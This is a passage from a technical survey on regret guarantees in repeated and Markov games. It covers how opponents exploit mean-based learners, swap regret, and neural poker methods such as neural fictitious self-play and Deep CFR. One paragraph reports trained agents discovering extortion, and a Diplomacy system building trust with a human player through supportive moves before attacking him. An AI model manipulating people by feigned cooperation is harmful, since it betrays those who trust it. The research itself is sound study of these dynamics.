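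The learner can only try combinations, and there are $2^H$ of them. With H = 30 that is about a billion, even though each step has at most two states and the learner at most two actions. A fixed policy that follows the secret string would collect the high payoff every time. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K, until K is of order $2^H$.

The problem remains even if the learner sees every move the opponent makes. Liu, Wang and Jin prove a similar exponential bound for this case, even when the opponent sticks to a single policy that depends on the history within each episode. Such an opponent can behave like an environment with hidden states. The same difficulty arises if the opponent picks one of only H Markov policies at random before each episode, because the learner doesn't know which one was picked.

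If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, a learner can achieve regret of order √K over K episodes against the best Markov policy. Against benchmarks that may depend on the history, the learner also needs the opponent to use few different policies. Liu, Wang and Jin show why with a game in which the learner must match the opponent's last move. The opponent draws a deterministic policy at random in each episode, so its H moves are coin flips and any learner matches the last one half the time on average. But for H = 20, there are over 500,000 possible sequences of the first 19 moves. Hardly any sequence occurs twice in a few thousand episodes, so a benchmark chosen in hindsight can list the last move that followed each one. It matches nearly every last move in those episodes but would be no help in the next.

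Computation is a separate obstacle. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that finding a best response to a single opponent with an unknown, unchanging policy is as hard as learning parity with noise if the opponent's moves can depend on the history. No efficient algorithm is known for learning parity with noise. If the policy is Markov, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. For opponents that change, Liu, Wang and Jin prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret under standard assumptions about computation. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent chooses each policy from a small known set and reveals it after using it.

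A weaker guarantee is still possible. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for zero-sum Markov games whose total shortfall from the game's value over $K$ episodes is at most of order $K^{2/3}$, however the opponent changes and even if the learner can't see the opponent's moves. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. Over many episodes, the learner's average payoff will be at least close to the game's value, but it may miss large gains against an opponent who plays badly.

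An agent can achieve low policy regret in Markov games if its opponent's responses are consistent enough to learn. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) gives algorithms with policy regret of order √T over T episodes under a condition that ensures this consistency. For opponents who remember several episodes, the bound gets worse if some possible situations rarely arise, and nobody knows whether this is avoidable. Some steps of the algorithms are computationally inefficient.

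Arora extends the √T rate to games where neither player fully observes the state. The opponent's policy in each episode may depend on the learner's last m policies, through a fixed rule that responds smoothly to small changes in them. A model retrained from scratch before every episode on the learner's last m policies could fit this description.

1. It finds all the models of the game and the opponent that fit the data so far reasonably well, and picks the policy with the highest payoff under the most favourable of them.
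2. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent can finish reacting to earlier policies.
3. It keeps playing the policy and recording the results, for up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes in successive periods, but stops early if the results contradict the model it chose.

Stopping early is essential because an optimistic learner favours policies about which it has little evidence, and without the check it could be stuck with a bad one for a constant fraction of the game. Arora also proves that no learner can improve on the √T rate in general, even against an opponent who never reacts, because finding the best of several uncertain options already incurs that much regret.

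The result also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually, with no cutoff. Such an opponent responds to a running average of the learner's policies, in which each policy's weight is multiplied by γ every episode. The learner then needs a longer waiting period, of about $\ln(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes. With γ = 0.99 and a million episodes, it discards the data from about 1,450 episodes after every policy change. The calculations needed to choose each policy are intractable in general, even when the learner knows the game.

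This setting is closer to an agent that keeps training than the slow-change condition is, because the opponent may change its policy in every episode and the benchmark includes the learner's influence on that policy. But the rule that turns the learner's play into the opponent's next policy must stay fixed. A developer who changes the training method or adds data from other games would change that rule, and Arora leaves opponents whose rule changes as an open problem.

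## Can other agents exploit a low-regret learner?

An opponent who knows how a learner learns can choose moves partly to influence the learner's later choices. Outside zero-sum games, low regret does not limit how much the opponent can gain this way. The usual benchmark is the opponent's Stackelberg value, which is the most the opponent can get by committing to one mixed strategy if the learner best-responds to it and breaks ties in the opponent's favor.

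Suppose two agents get nothing unless they pick the same side. If both pick Left, the opponent gets 2 and the learner gets 1. If both pick Right, the payoffs are reversed. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 2, because the learner's best response to Left is Left. The opponent can get nearly 2 per round from any Hannan consistent learner by always playing Left, because each round in which the learner plays Right adds 1 to its regret, so those rounds must become rare.

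Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an opponent can get an average payoff as close to its Stackelberg value as it likes in any game where the learner has no weakly dominated actions. The opponent adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly, so that the intended response is strictly the learner's best one. It has to know the learner's payoffs but not the learning rule. Low regret therefore doesn't protect a learner in these games from an opponent who commits to a fixed strategy. Whether the opponent can get more by changing its play over time depends on the learning rule.

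### Sampled fictitious play is mean-based

Mark Braverman and three colleagues defined mean-based learners in 2018. A mean-based learner picks an action with probability at most γ if that action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds and γ tends to zero as T grows. Sampled fictitious play meets this definition by the derivation below, which is not from the literature.

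Let payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and suppose action i trails action j by γT points at some stage. The learner picks i only if i is level with j or ahead of it in the random half of the record. In that half, j's lead averages γT/2. Each past round contributes either nothing or the payoff difference, which is at most 2 in size. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sampled lead falls γT/2 short of its average is at most

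$$\exp\Big(-\frac{2(\gamma T/2)^2}{4T}\Big)=e^{-\gamma^2T/8}.$$

With $\gamma=2\sqrt{(\ln T)/T}$, this is $1/\sqrt T$, which is below γ. In a game of a million rounds, an action 7,400 points behind has at most one chance in 1,000 of being picked. Sampling makes the learner's next pick hard to guess when the record is balanced, but anyone who has the record can predict the pick almost perfectly when one action is far ahead.

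### Building up a record and using it

Deng and colleagues give a game in which this predictability is costly. Each cell shows the opponent's payoff and then the learner's. (They use a small number that depends on the learner where the table has 0.1.)

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

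The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it can't bring this about by committing to a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Top with probability p between 1/2 and 10/11, the learner responds with Right, but the opponent averages 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. If p is above 10/11, the learner responds with Left and the opponent gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

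Now let the opponent play Top for 5,000 rounds and Bottom for another 5,000, against a learner that always picks the leading action.

| Rounds | Opponent | Totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Learner | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5,000 | Top | 500, −5,000, 0 | Left | 0 | 500 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | 0, −4,500, 0 | Left | 0 | −500 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | −4,500, 0, 0 | Right | 9,000 | 0 |

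The opponent averages 0.9 per round, and the average approaches 1 if we replace the 0.1 with smaller numbers. Mid is the best response to Bottom throughout the second half, but its total payoff fell so far behind in the first half that the learner never plays it. The learner has no external regret because it earned 0 in total, and the best fixed action would also have earned 0.

Sampled fictitious play does hardly any better. Its noise reaches about 100 points by the end, so it starts to try Mid only in roughly the last hundred rounds, and I estimate that the opponent still averages about 0.88. New coin flips each round don't protect the learner, because the opponent fixes its whole plan in advance and never looks at the learner's picks. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every mean-based learner.

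Braverman's group had found the effect in auctions. Suppose that in each round an item is worth 1 or 2 to a buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. A seller with a fixed price earns at most 1 per round on average, since a price of 1 always sells and a price of 2 sells half the time. If the buyer is mean-based, the seller can design a changing auction that extracts nearly the item's full average value, 1.5, and leaves the buyer with almost no gain.

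### How low swap regret prevents it

In the last 4,500 rounds of the example, replacing Right with Mid would have earned the learner one more point each time. Its swap regret is therefore 0.45 per round. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero.

To see why, we can group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the opponent's moves average out to some mixture. If Right is a best response to that mixture, the opponent's average payoff in those rounds is at most what it could have earned by committing to the mixture, and so at most the Stackelberg value. Low swap regret means that each action the learner uses often is close to a best response to the opponent's average mixture in the rounds where the learner played it.

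Hartline explains that the Blum–Mansour method keeps a separate record for each action, so in the example the record for Right is nearly empty when the learner switches to Right. Mid earns a point in every new round and soon leads in that record. The learner then moves to Mid, and the opponent gets −2 per round instead of 2.

This protection can arrive slowly. In another of Hartline's examples, the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns 0.01 for playing Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But a learner who always plays Left against Up has a regret of only 0.01 per round, while the opponent earns 1. An average swap regret of 0.005 still allows the opponent to earn 0.5 per round.

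A learner with only two actions doesn't need a special rule. Only three swaps would change its play: always use the first action, always use the second, or exchange the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two, and low external regret already limits both. So in any game where the learner has two actions, including the matching game, sampled fictitious play limits the opponent to its Stackelberg value.

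With three or more actions, low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient to keep an opponent from earning much more than its Stackelberg value per round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a rule has total swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than T times its Stackelberg value. The paper constructs the game from that sequence, giving the opponent one move for each round's payoffs and half of what the learner would gain from the best swap. The opponent earns R/2 by playing the moves in order. If it commits to a mixture instead, the learner best-responds, so no swap helps and the opponent earns nothing.

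The construction gives the opponent half a point each time the learner plays Right against Bottom, which totals 2,250 points over the record in the table above. The theorem guarantees only that such a game exists, so an opponent with different payoffs might not benefit from the same weakness.

Learners with private information need more protection. In the auction, the buyer knows what the item is worth and the seller doesn't. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which an opponent can still exploit a learner that runs a separate low-swap-regret rule for each possible value of its private information. They define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low is enough to hold the opponent to its Stackelberg value. The general method for doing so is practical only if the private information has few possible values.

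### The small gain left in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the learner loses whatever the opponent gains above the value of the game, so the opponent's total surplus can't exceed the learner's regret. The average surplus per round must approach zero, but the total can keep growing. On the half-point sequence, for example, an opponent who gains whatever sampled fictitious play loses would be about 40 points ahead after 10,000 rounds.

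*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies follow-the-regularized-leader rules, a family that includes exponential weights. It gives explicit strategies that an opponent can use to force regret that matches the classical upper bound up to a constant factor. The strategies have to exploit the learner's particular update rule.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) find in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that noise in the learner's running totals doesn't prevent this for the same family of rules. Against a learner whose step size shrinks like 1/√t, an opponent who always plays the same strategy gains at most a constant amount, however long the game. But an opponent who knows the rule can gain on the order of √T by varying its play, without seeing the noise. One way is to estimate the learner's average long-run response and shift its play towards a strategy that exploits it. If the opponent can't estimate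 that response well or can't gain from it, it can instead alternate between strategies and exploit the learner's adjustments, provided the learner still reacts enough to small changes in the totals. The theorems don't cover sampled fictitious play, which has no regularizer. Even where they apply, a gain of √T is only 0.001 per round after a million rounds.

### Several learners at once

Low swap regret protects a single learner from manipulation, but not necessarily a group of learners. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, motivated by online marketplaces where the owner faces many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. In their example game, two learners and an opponent each pick 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 if the two learners pick different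 numbers.

If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, their counts never differ by more than one. Each learner then chooses almost at random, independently of the other, so their choices differ about half the time and the opponent averages about 1/2. Any fixed mixed strategy earns less. Even if the opponent flips a fair coin each round, one number usually gets ahead by chance, and because both learners see the same record, they lean the same way and differ less often.

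Collina and colleagues prove this for two learners that use the Blum–Mansour method with exponential weights, which gives each low swap regret. The proof guarantees the opponent an advantage of only about 0.000006 per round. The true advantage is about 0.015, by a rough calculation that is not in the paper.

Two learners using sampled fictitious play would give the opponent far more, even though they also have low swap regret because they have only two actions. (This calculation, too, is not from the literature.) When the record comes from a fair coin, its imbalance is the same size as the sampling noise, so each learner's probability p of picking 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both learners have the same p, so they pick different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 1/3. A biased coin gives the opponent even less, but alternating raises its payoff from 1/3 to 1/2.

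A group of learners can close this gap if they agree on a method beforehand. In the scheme of Collina and colleagues, each learner uses the public record of the opponent's moves in every round to compute the same Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, then plays its own part in that equilibrium. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of outcomes in which the learners best-respond to the opponent and to each other. The opponent can reach the best of these outcomes for itself with a fixed strategy. To guard against partners who abandon the agreement, a learner can compare its payoffs with those the agreement predicts and switch permanently to an ordinary low-swap-regret rule if they differ too much.

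Finding a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method of preventing exploitation can avoid this difficulty. They consider an opponent who can bet, in each round, that one of two learners would gain by switching to a particular action. The opponent earns exactly that gain, so it profits whenever the learners are out of equilibrium. If the learners keep the opponent's average profit close to zero, they must come close to an equilibrium in some round. Learners who could do this efficiently in every game could therefore be used to compute approximate equilibria of any two-player game efficiently.

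Sharing secret random numbers would solve the problem, because the learners could then act as a single player. But competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

### What exploitation costs the learner

An opponent's gain does not have to come at the learner's expense. The two learners who face an alternating opponent lose nothing, since each matches half the time whether the opponent alternates or flips a coin. In the game with Top and Bottom, the learner averaged 0, which is the most it can guarantee itself and so the lowest average consistent with low regret. If the opponent had always played Top, one of its best fixed strategies, the learner would have averaged 0.1. Exploiting the learner therefore gained the opponent 0.9 per round, while the learner lost at most 0.1. The buyer in the auction, however, loses almost everything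 it would have gained from trade.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules when the opponent knows the rule and plays its best long-run response. One rule dominates another if the learner earns at least as much with it whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and substantially more for some of those payoffs. No rule dominates a low-swap-regret rule, and all low-swap-regret rules are equivalent because an opponent can produce the same long-run outcomes against any of them. But in some games another rule dominates every follow-the-regularized-leader rule, including exponential weights.

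The example comes from research on contracts. We can think of the learner as a worker who chooses how hard to work, and the opponent as an employer who either pays or doesn't.

| Worker's payoff | Employer doesn't pay | Employer pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Full effort | −1/2 | 1/2 |

For 6,000 rounds, the employer pays two thirds of the time, and a mean-based worker makes a full effort and earns 1,000 points. Then the employer stops paying. The worker switches to some effort and keeps at it for another 6,000 rounds, because the earlier payments keep that action's average payoff above that of no effort. By the end it has lost the 1,000 points it earned. It has no external regret, since never working would also have earned nothing. Its swap regret is 1/12 per round, because it would have kept the 1,000 points if it had made no effort in the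 rounds where it made some effort.

Low swap regret is not always the better choice for a learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that the rule that dominates often does not have low swap regret, and that in some contract settings both sides do better when the learner is exploitable. A small change to the game with Top and Bottom illustrates this, though the change is not from the literature. The learner now gets an extra point whenever the opponent plays Bottom, and the opponent gets 0.1 when it plays Top against Left. The learner's choices stay the same, because the extra point doesn't depend on them.

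| Learner | Opponent's plan | Opponent averages | Learner averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low swap regret | Always Top | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean-based | Top, then Bottom | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Such an arrangement may harm third parties. In the market that Hartline, Wang and Zhang constructed to test collusion audits, one seller leads a mean-based rival into high prices, which benefits both sellers at their customers' expense.

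A learner with partial information about its opponents' payoffs can choose its rule accordingly. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to compute the learner's best low-regret rule in polynomial time when the opponent's payoffs are drawn from a known list with known probabilities. Under this rule, the learner in effect offers each type of opponent an outcome that suits both sides, and switches to low-swap-regret play if the opponent departs from it.

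### Could an opponent find such a strategy unaided?

A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on the differences between its actions' total payoffs, and each of the opponent's moves shifts those differences in a known direction. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the opponent's best plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) finds that strategizing against such learners is intractable in general. However, a good plan can be much easier to find than the best one, and the plan in the example has only two steps.

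An opponent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has a harder task. It could try to infer them by testing how the learner responds to different mixed strategies. But a mean-based learner responds to the average of all past play, so each test must last long enough to shift that average. If each test has to last as long as all previous play, 20 tests take about a million rounds. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) finds that this approach has an exponential overhead.

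Some evidence suggests that trained agents discover ways to influence other learners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes two experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents that took into account how their actions would change the other agent's next update. These agents arrived at tit-for-tat, whereas agents trained independently had kept defecting. In a 2022 follow-up by Chris Lu and colleagues, agents with no explicit model of the other agent found a form of extortion, a strategy theorists had described only in 2012. The extorting player makes cooperation the other side's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains.

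Both experiments used small games, and the target agents were ordinary reinforcement learners, not Hannan consistent ones. The results make it plausible that training could also find a plan like Top-then-Bottom, but neither experiment tested this.

The closest case in *AI Finds A Way* to an agent building up a record of play and then exploiting it involves a human victim. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, recalled a game against Meta's system Diplodocus in which the players could not talk. Diplodocus made a series of supportive moves that had no tactical purpose. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it attacked immediately. This is one player's recollection of one game, and a person is not a mean-based learner. An agent may not need to discover the strategies that exploit mean-based learners, because they have been in print since 2018.

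## Do networks trained on stored games keep the guarantee?

A neural network seldom computes an exact best response. It improves through many small adjustments, and a proof about best responses may not survive that. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, trained poker agents in self-play, meaning that the learning agents play each other. Their method, neural fictitious self-play, repeats this loop:

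1. The agents play, each choosing moves with its current network.
2. Each agent stores the situation, its move, the payoff and the next situation in a replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of stored moves.
4. It takes a gradient step, a small change to the network's weights that brings the predicted values of those moves closer to what they led to.
5. It plays on with the adjusted network.

The table compares this loop with sampled fictitious play. The figures are for Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards.

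| | Sampled fictitious play | Heinrich and Silver's agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Every past round | The latest 200,000 moves |
| Sample | A fresh random half | Batches of 128 moves |
| Response | Exact best response to the sample | Two gradient steps per 128 moves played |
| Payoffs used | Every action's | Only the chosen action's |
| Carried over to the next round | Only the record | The record and all the network's weights |

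The network's weights still carry the effect of earlier batches, so the agent averages over far more data than the 128 items in one batch. It therefore doesn't best-respond to a single batch, and its batch size doesn't act like the fixed sample size that causes a lasting loss. But the averaging also removes most of the randomness that the theorem needs. One more batch hardly changes the network, so its preferred move in a given situation is usually the same as before, and an adaptive opponent can exploit that just as it can exploit a reused sample.

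### A small error can cost the whole guarantee

Suppose a learner in the matching game draws a fresh random half of the record every round, as Li and Tewari require, but keeps its last pick unless the other side did better in the sample by more than 0.01 per round. (This example is not from the literature.) Its choice is always within 0.01 of the best response to its sample, but an opponent who plays the opposite of its last pick wins nearly every round. After a million rounds, the lead in the record has to swing by about 20,000 points before the learner switches sides, and after the switch it starts losing again. The learner averages close to 0 per round, while the better fixed side averages about 1/2.

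Fresh sampling doesn't help because by then it shifts the comparison by only about 0.001 per round, too little to overcome the learner's bias toward its current action. A constant error does much less harm, since a learner that always overrated Left by 0.01 would lose at most about 0.01 per round. The damage comes from errors that favour the learner's current action, and a network that starts each adjustment from its current weights seems likely to make such errors.

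### Stale samples

A replay buffer also contains games with agents that have since changed. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this matters in the computer game StarCraft. Teams of three or five soldiers fought equally large teams controlled by the game's own program. Each soldier had its own learner, so each learner's teammates kept changing as they learned.

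Learners without a replay buffer did poorly in every test, and learners with an ordinary buffer did better, although much of their data was out of date. Without varied stored games, the networks fitted only their latest behaviour and were inaccurate in situations that now rarely came up.

Labelling each observation with the training iteration and the rate of random exploration at the time helped further. Networks that received only the current observation improved a lot. Recurrent networks, which also keep track of what has happened so far in the episode, gained less, and with three soldiers they gained nothing. They could already distinguish games from early and late in training by how random the soldiers' moves looked.

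Foerster and colleagues also tried importance weights, which give a stored sample more influence the more likely the teammates' current policies are to repeat the moves they made in it, but this helped only slightly. As exploration fell towards 2 percent, most of the weights became tiny, and few samples had much effect.

These tasks were cooperative and the enemy never learned, so the results provide little evidence about regret. They do suggest that storing only recent games is a poor way to deal with other agents whose play changes.

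### Neural fictitious self-play

The convergence results for fictitious play apply to the players' average play, so each of Heinrich and Silver's agents trains a second network to imitate its own past best responses. Each agent plays this average policy in 90 percent of games and its current best response in the other 10 percent. It adds moves to the second network's memory only in games where it plays the best response.

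That memory holds 2 million moves and uses reservoir sampling. Once it is full, the nth move enters with probability 2,000,000/n and replaces a random entry, which gives every past move the same chance of being in the memory. This keeps the record balanced over time, but the contents change slowly, so the reservoir doesn't provide the fresh randomness of Li and Tewari's rule.

Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses. A later version allows approximate ones if their errors shrink to zero, but nobody has proved that a network's errors do, so the evidence for the neural version is experimental. Experiments usually measure exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent would win on average against a fixed policy.

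In Leduc hold'em, the agents reached an exploitability of 0.06. For comparison, *BluffJAX* (2026) gives 2.37 for a player who acts at random, though definitions of exploitability can differ by a factor of two. Training diverged when the researchers replaced the reservoir with a sliding window of recent moves. Agents that used only ordinary Q-learning, with no average policy in their play, remained highly exploitable, and even their average behaviour did not approach equilibrium.

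In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, the agents lost to the top three programs from a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand.

### Deep CFR

Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, has a closer link to Hannan consistency. It runs regret matching separately at each decision point, that is, each combination of cards and past bets that a player can distinguish. It weights the payoffs at each point by the probability that chance and the opponent would let the player reach it. The player's regret in the whole game is then at most the sum of the largest regret at each decision point, so in two-player zero-sum games the average strategies approach equilibrium.

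Large games have too many decision points to store every regret in a table. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the table with a network that predicts the regrets, which lets similar situations share data. In each iteration, the program goes through thousands of partial games, trying all of one player's actions but sampling one action each time the opponent or chance moves. It stores the regrets in a reservoir of 40 million entries, trains a new network on them, and applies regret matching to that network's predictions.

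This solves the problem of seeing only the chosen action's payoff, but it requires a simulator that can return to the same point and try another action, and a log of games with outsiders cannot do that. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) notes that the sampling scheme relies on a perfect simulator.

Brown and colleagues prove that if the memories are large enough, average regret in a long run is, with high probability, at most

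$$4\,|I|\sqrt{|A|\,\Delta\,\varepsilon},$$

where |I| is the number of the player's decision points, |A| the largest number of actions at any of them, and Δ the range of payoffs. The last term, ε, is how far the network's average squared error exceeds the lowest achievable. The bound doesn't vanish however long training lasts, so at best it gives the weaker ε-version of Hannan consistency.

The bound is also far too loose to use. Brown and colleagues' main test game, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, has over a billion decision points. If each player has half of them, with three actions and a payoff range of 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below about $10^{-19}$.

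The method performs much better than that suggests. In the shortened game, its exploitability was 37 thousandths of a big blind, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play. In full limit hold'em, it beat neural fictitious self-play by 43 thousandths of a big blind per game. But *BluffJAX* reports that the method struggled with Leduc hold'em, although 100 iterations nearly solved Kuhn poker, which has only three cards.

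Brown and colleagues also changed one component at a time. With a sliding window in place of the reservoir, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full, even though the window held samples from many iterations. When they kept training one network instead of starting a new one in each iteration, final exploitability was about 50 percent higher. They suspect that a single network gets stuck in poor solutions as its target changes. That would be similar to the reluctance to switch in the example above, although the experiment didn't test for it.

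### Storing policies instead of moves

Another approach stores whole policies, so that old opponents can play new games. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, policy-space response oracles. Each player starts with one random policy. The program plays the stored policies against each other, fills in a table of average payoffs, and computes a mixture of policies for each player. It then trains a new policy against the other players' mixtures, adds it to the stored policies, and repeats. If the mixtures give every stored policy equal weight, the method is a form of fictitious play.

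When the mixtures are equilibria of the table and the new policies are exact best responses, the method is the older double oracle algorithm, which finds an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game. It may have to add every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse.

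Lanctot and colleagues also used regret matching and exponential weights to compute the mixtures. These rules choose among the stored policies, so they limit regret only relative to those policies. If ten stored policies all make the same mistake, a mixture of them can have no regret by this measure and still make that mistake in every game.

In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) trained all players' new policies on one shared set of stored games, because training each policy separately takes many games. This worked nearly as well as separate training in Kuhn poker, but in Leduc hold'em progress stalled because the stored games covered too few of the situations a best response would reach.

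Adding exploration while collecting the games largely solved this. The best version mixed in moves from the new policies still in training, and came close to the standard method with half as many training games. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that if exploration replaces a share δ of moves, and each new policy is within ε of the best response to the resulting play, the final mixtures are within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium, where R is the range of payoffs. Their best version used δ = 0.5, which makes the exploration term 2Rδ equal to R. Every pair of strategies already meets that bound, because no player can gain more than R by switching. At δ = 0.1, the best setting for purely random exploration, the term is still 0.2R.

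The stronger proofs that exist depend on fresh data. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023), the learners keep their old policies but discard the old games, and they play new games with those policies in every round of training. Joint play then provably approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, even with many players, if each player's values are linear in known features. The proof requires self-play, because the program has to control all the players to sample their behaviour repeatedly. The method needs on the order of $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ games for m players, H steps per game, d features and an error of ε. For two players, ten steps, ten features and an error of 0.1, that is more than $10^{19}$ games.

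### When early choices depend on later ones

A player in a game with several steps can have low regret at every decision and still play badly. Vojtěch Kovařík and Viliam Lisý prove this in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* for programs that run a separate learner at each point of a game tree. In their example, the learner first chooses Stop, which scores 0, or Continue, which leads to one round of the matching game. Always continuing and then choosing by coin flip scores 1/2 on average.

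Suppose the matching game, whenever play reaches it, pays 1 and 0 alternately. The first choice follows a pattern that repeats every four rounds.

| Round | First choice | What Continue pays in this round | Learner earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Continue | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Continue | 0 | 0 |

The players in the matching game learn only when play reaches them. After round 1 their next result is a 0, and it stays in place until the learner continues again in round 4. Continue therefore appears to be worth 1/4, which is what the learner earned, so there is no regret at the first choice. There is also none in the matching game, where both players use each side half the time. But a learner who had continued every round would have received 1s and 0s alternately and averaged 1/2.

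Kovařík and Lisý use this pattern in a proof, with rules that are Hannan consistent against every opponent. The players follow the pattern, check at random that the others are too, and switch to an ordinary low-regret rule if they are not. Such rules are contrived, and regret matching and Exp3 did approach equilibrium in tests. The problem also disappears if the first choice uses the average of all results from the matching game so far, which tends to 1/2. CFR avoids the problem by accounting for decision points that play doesn't reach.

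The counterexample extends to Markov games and to games with hidden information. Networks trained by Q-learning have the same structure, because they estimate the value of an early move from the rewards of later play, which is still changing.

### Average and current policies

These equilibrium results cover only average play, and the current policy may keep cycling. Suppose training in the matching game swings a policy back and forth between 90 percent Left and 90 percent Right. The average policy plays each side half the time, so no opponent can exploit it. But an opponent who knows the current policy can win up to 90 percent of the time. If a developer releases only the latest network, the results don't cover it.

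Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, point out that a simulator can compute the average after training, but that in real settings averaging requires long records and still doesn't describe the population at any one time. Deep CFR trains a separate network to approximate the average. Brown and colleagues also describe storing the network from every iteration instead and picking one at random at the start of each game, which avoids the approximation error but takes more storage.

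Published scores are often for the average policy too. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) evaluates policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly towards higher payoffs. It scores averages of the policies from late in training because the current policies cycle around the equilibrium.

### Which methods are hardest to exploit?

If theoretical guarantees carried over to networks, methods derived from fictitious play and CFR should do better than general-purpose ones. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They used five games with between 6 and 27 million decision points, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which the players can't see each other's moves. These games are large, but small enough to compute exploitability exactly. On each game, they ran 50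 settings of each of seven methods three times, then ran the best five settings ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

Three policy-gradient methods did best. Neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. Policy-space response oracles mostly did poorly, and ESCHER, the method based on CFR, did poorly throughout. Rudolph and colleagues stress that their test was limited, since four of the five games are similar, each older family had one representative (Deep CFR was not included), and exploitability was probably still falling when training stopped.

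The successful methods may be closer to the theory than they look. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, maximises expected payoff minus a penalty for moving far from the previous policy and a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference policy. If the reference is uniform and q(a) is the value of action a, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\big(\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\big)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)},$$

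where η is the step size and α the strength of the pull towards the reference. With α = 0 this is exponential weights. With αη = 0.01, the influence of an old payoff halves about every 70 steps. This fading helps the current policy settle down in self-play, but it also rules out Hannan consistency, because against an opponent with a fixed bias the policy settles where smooth fictitious play with a fixed β of 1/α would.

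Studies from 2026 mostly support policy gradients. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a refined policy-gradient method that is at least 15 percent less exploitable than standard ones and uses about 5 percent more computation. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) tests a small takeover auction with about 6,655 states. It reports an exploitability of 0.0007 for the averaged policy of one policy-gradient method and 0.0069 for exact CFR, though CFR would have improved with a longer run. A simpler policy-gradient method stalled near 0.37, so the choice of policy-gradient algorithm matters a great deal.

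### Facing outsiders

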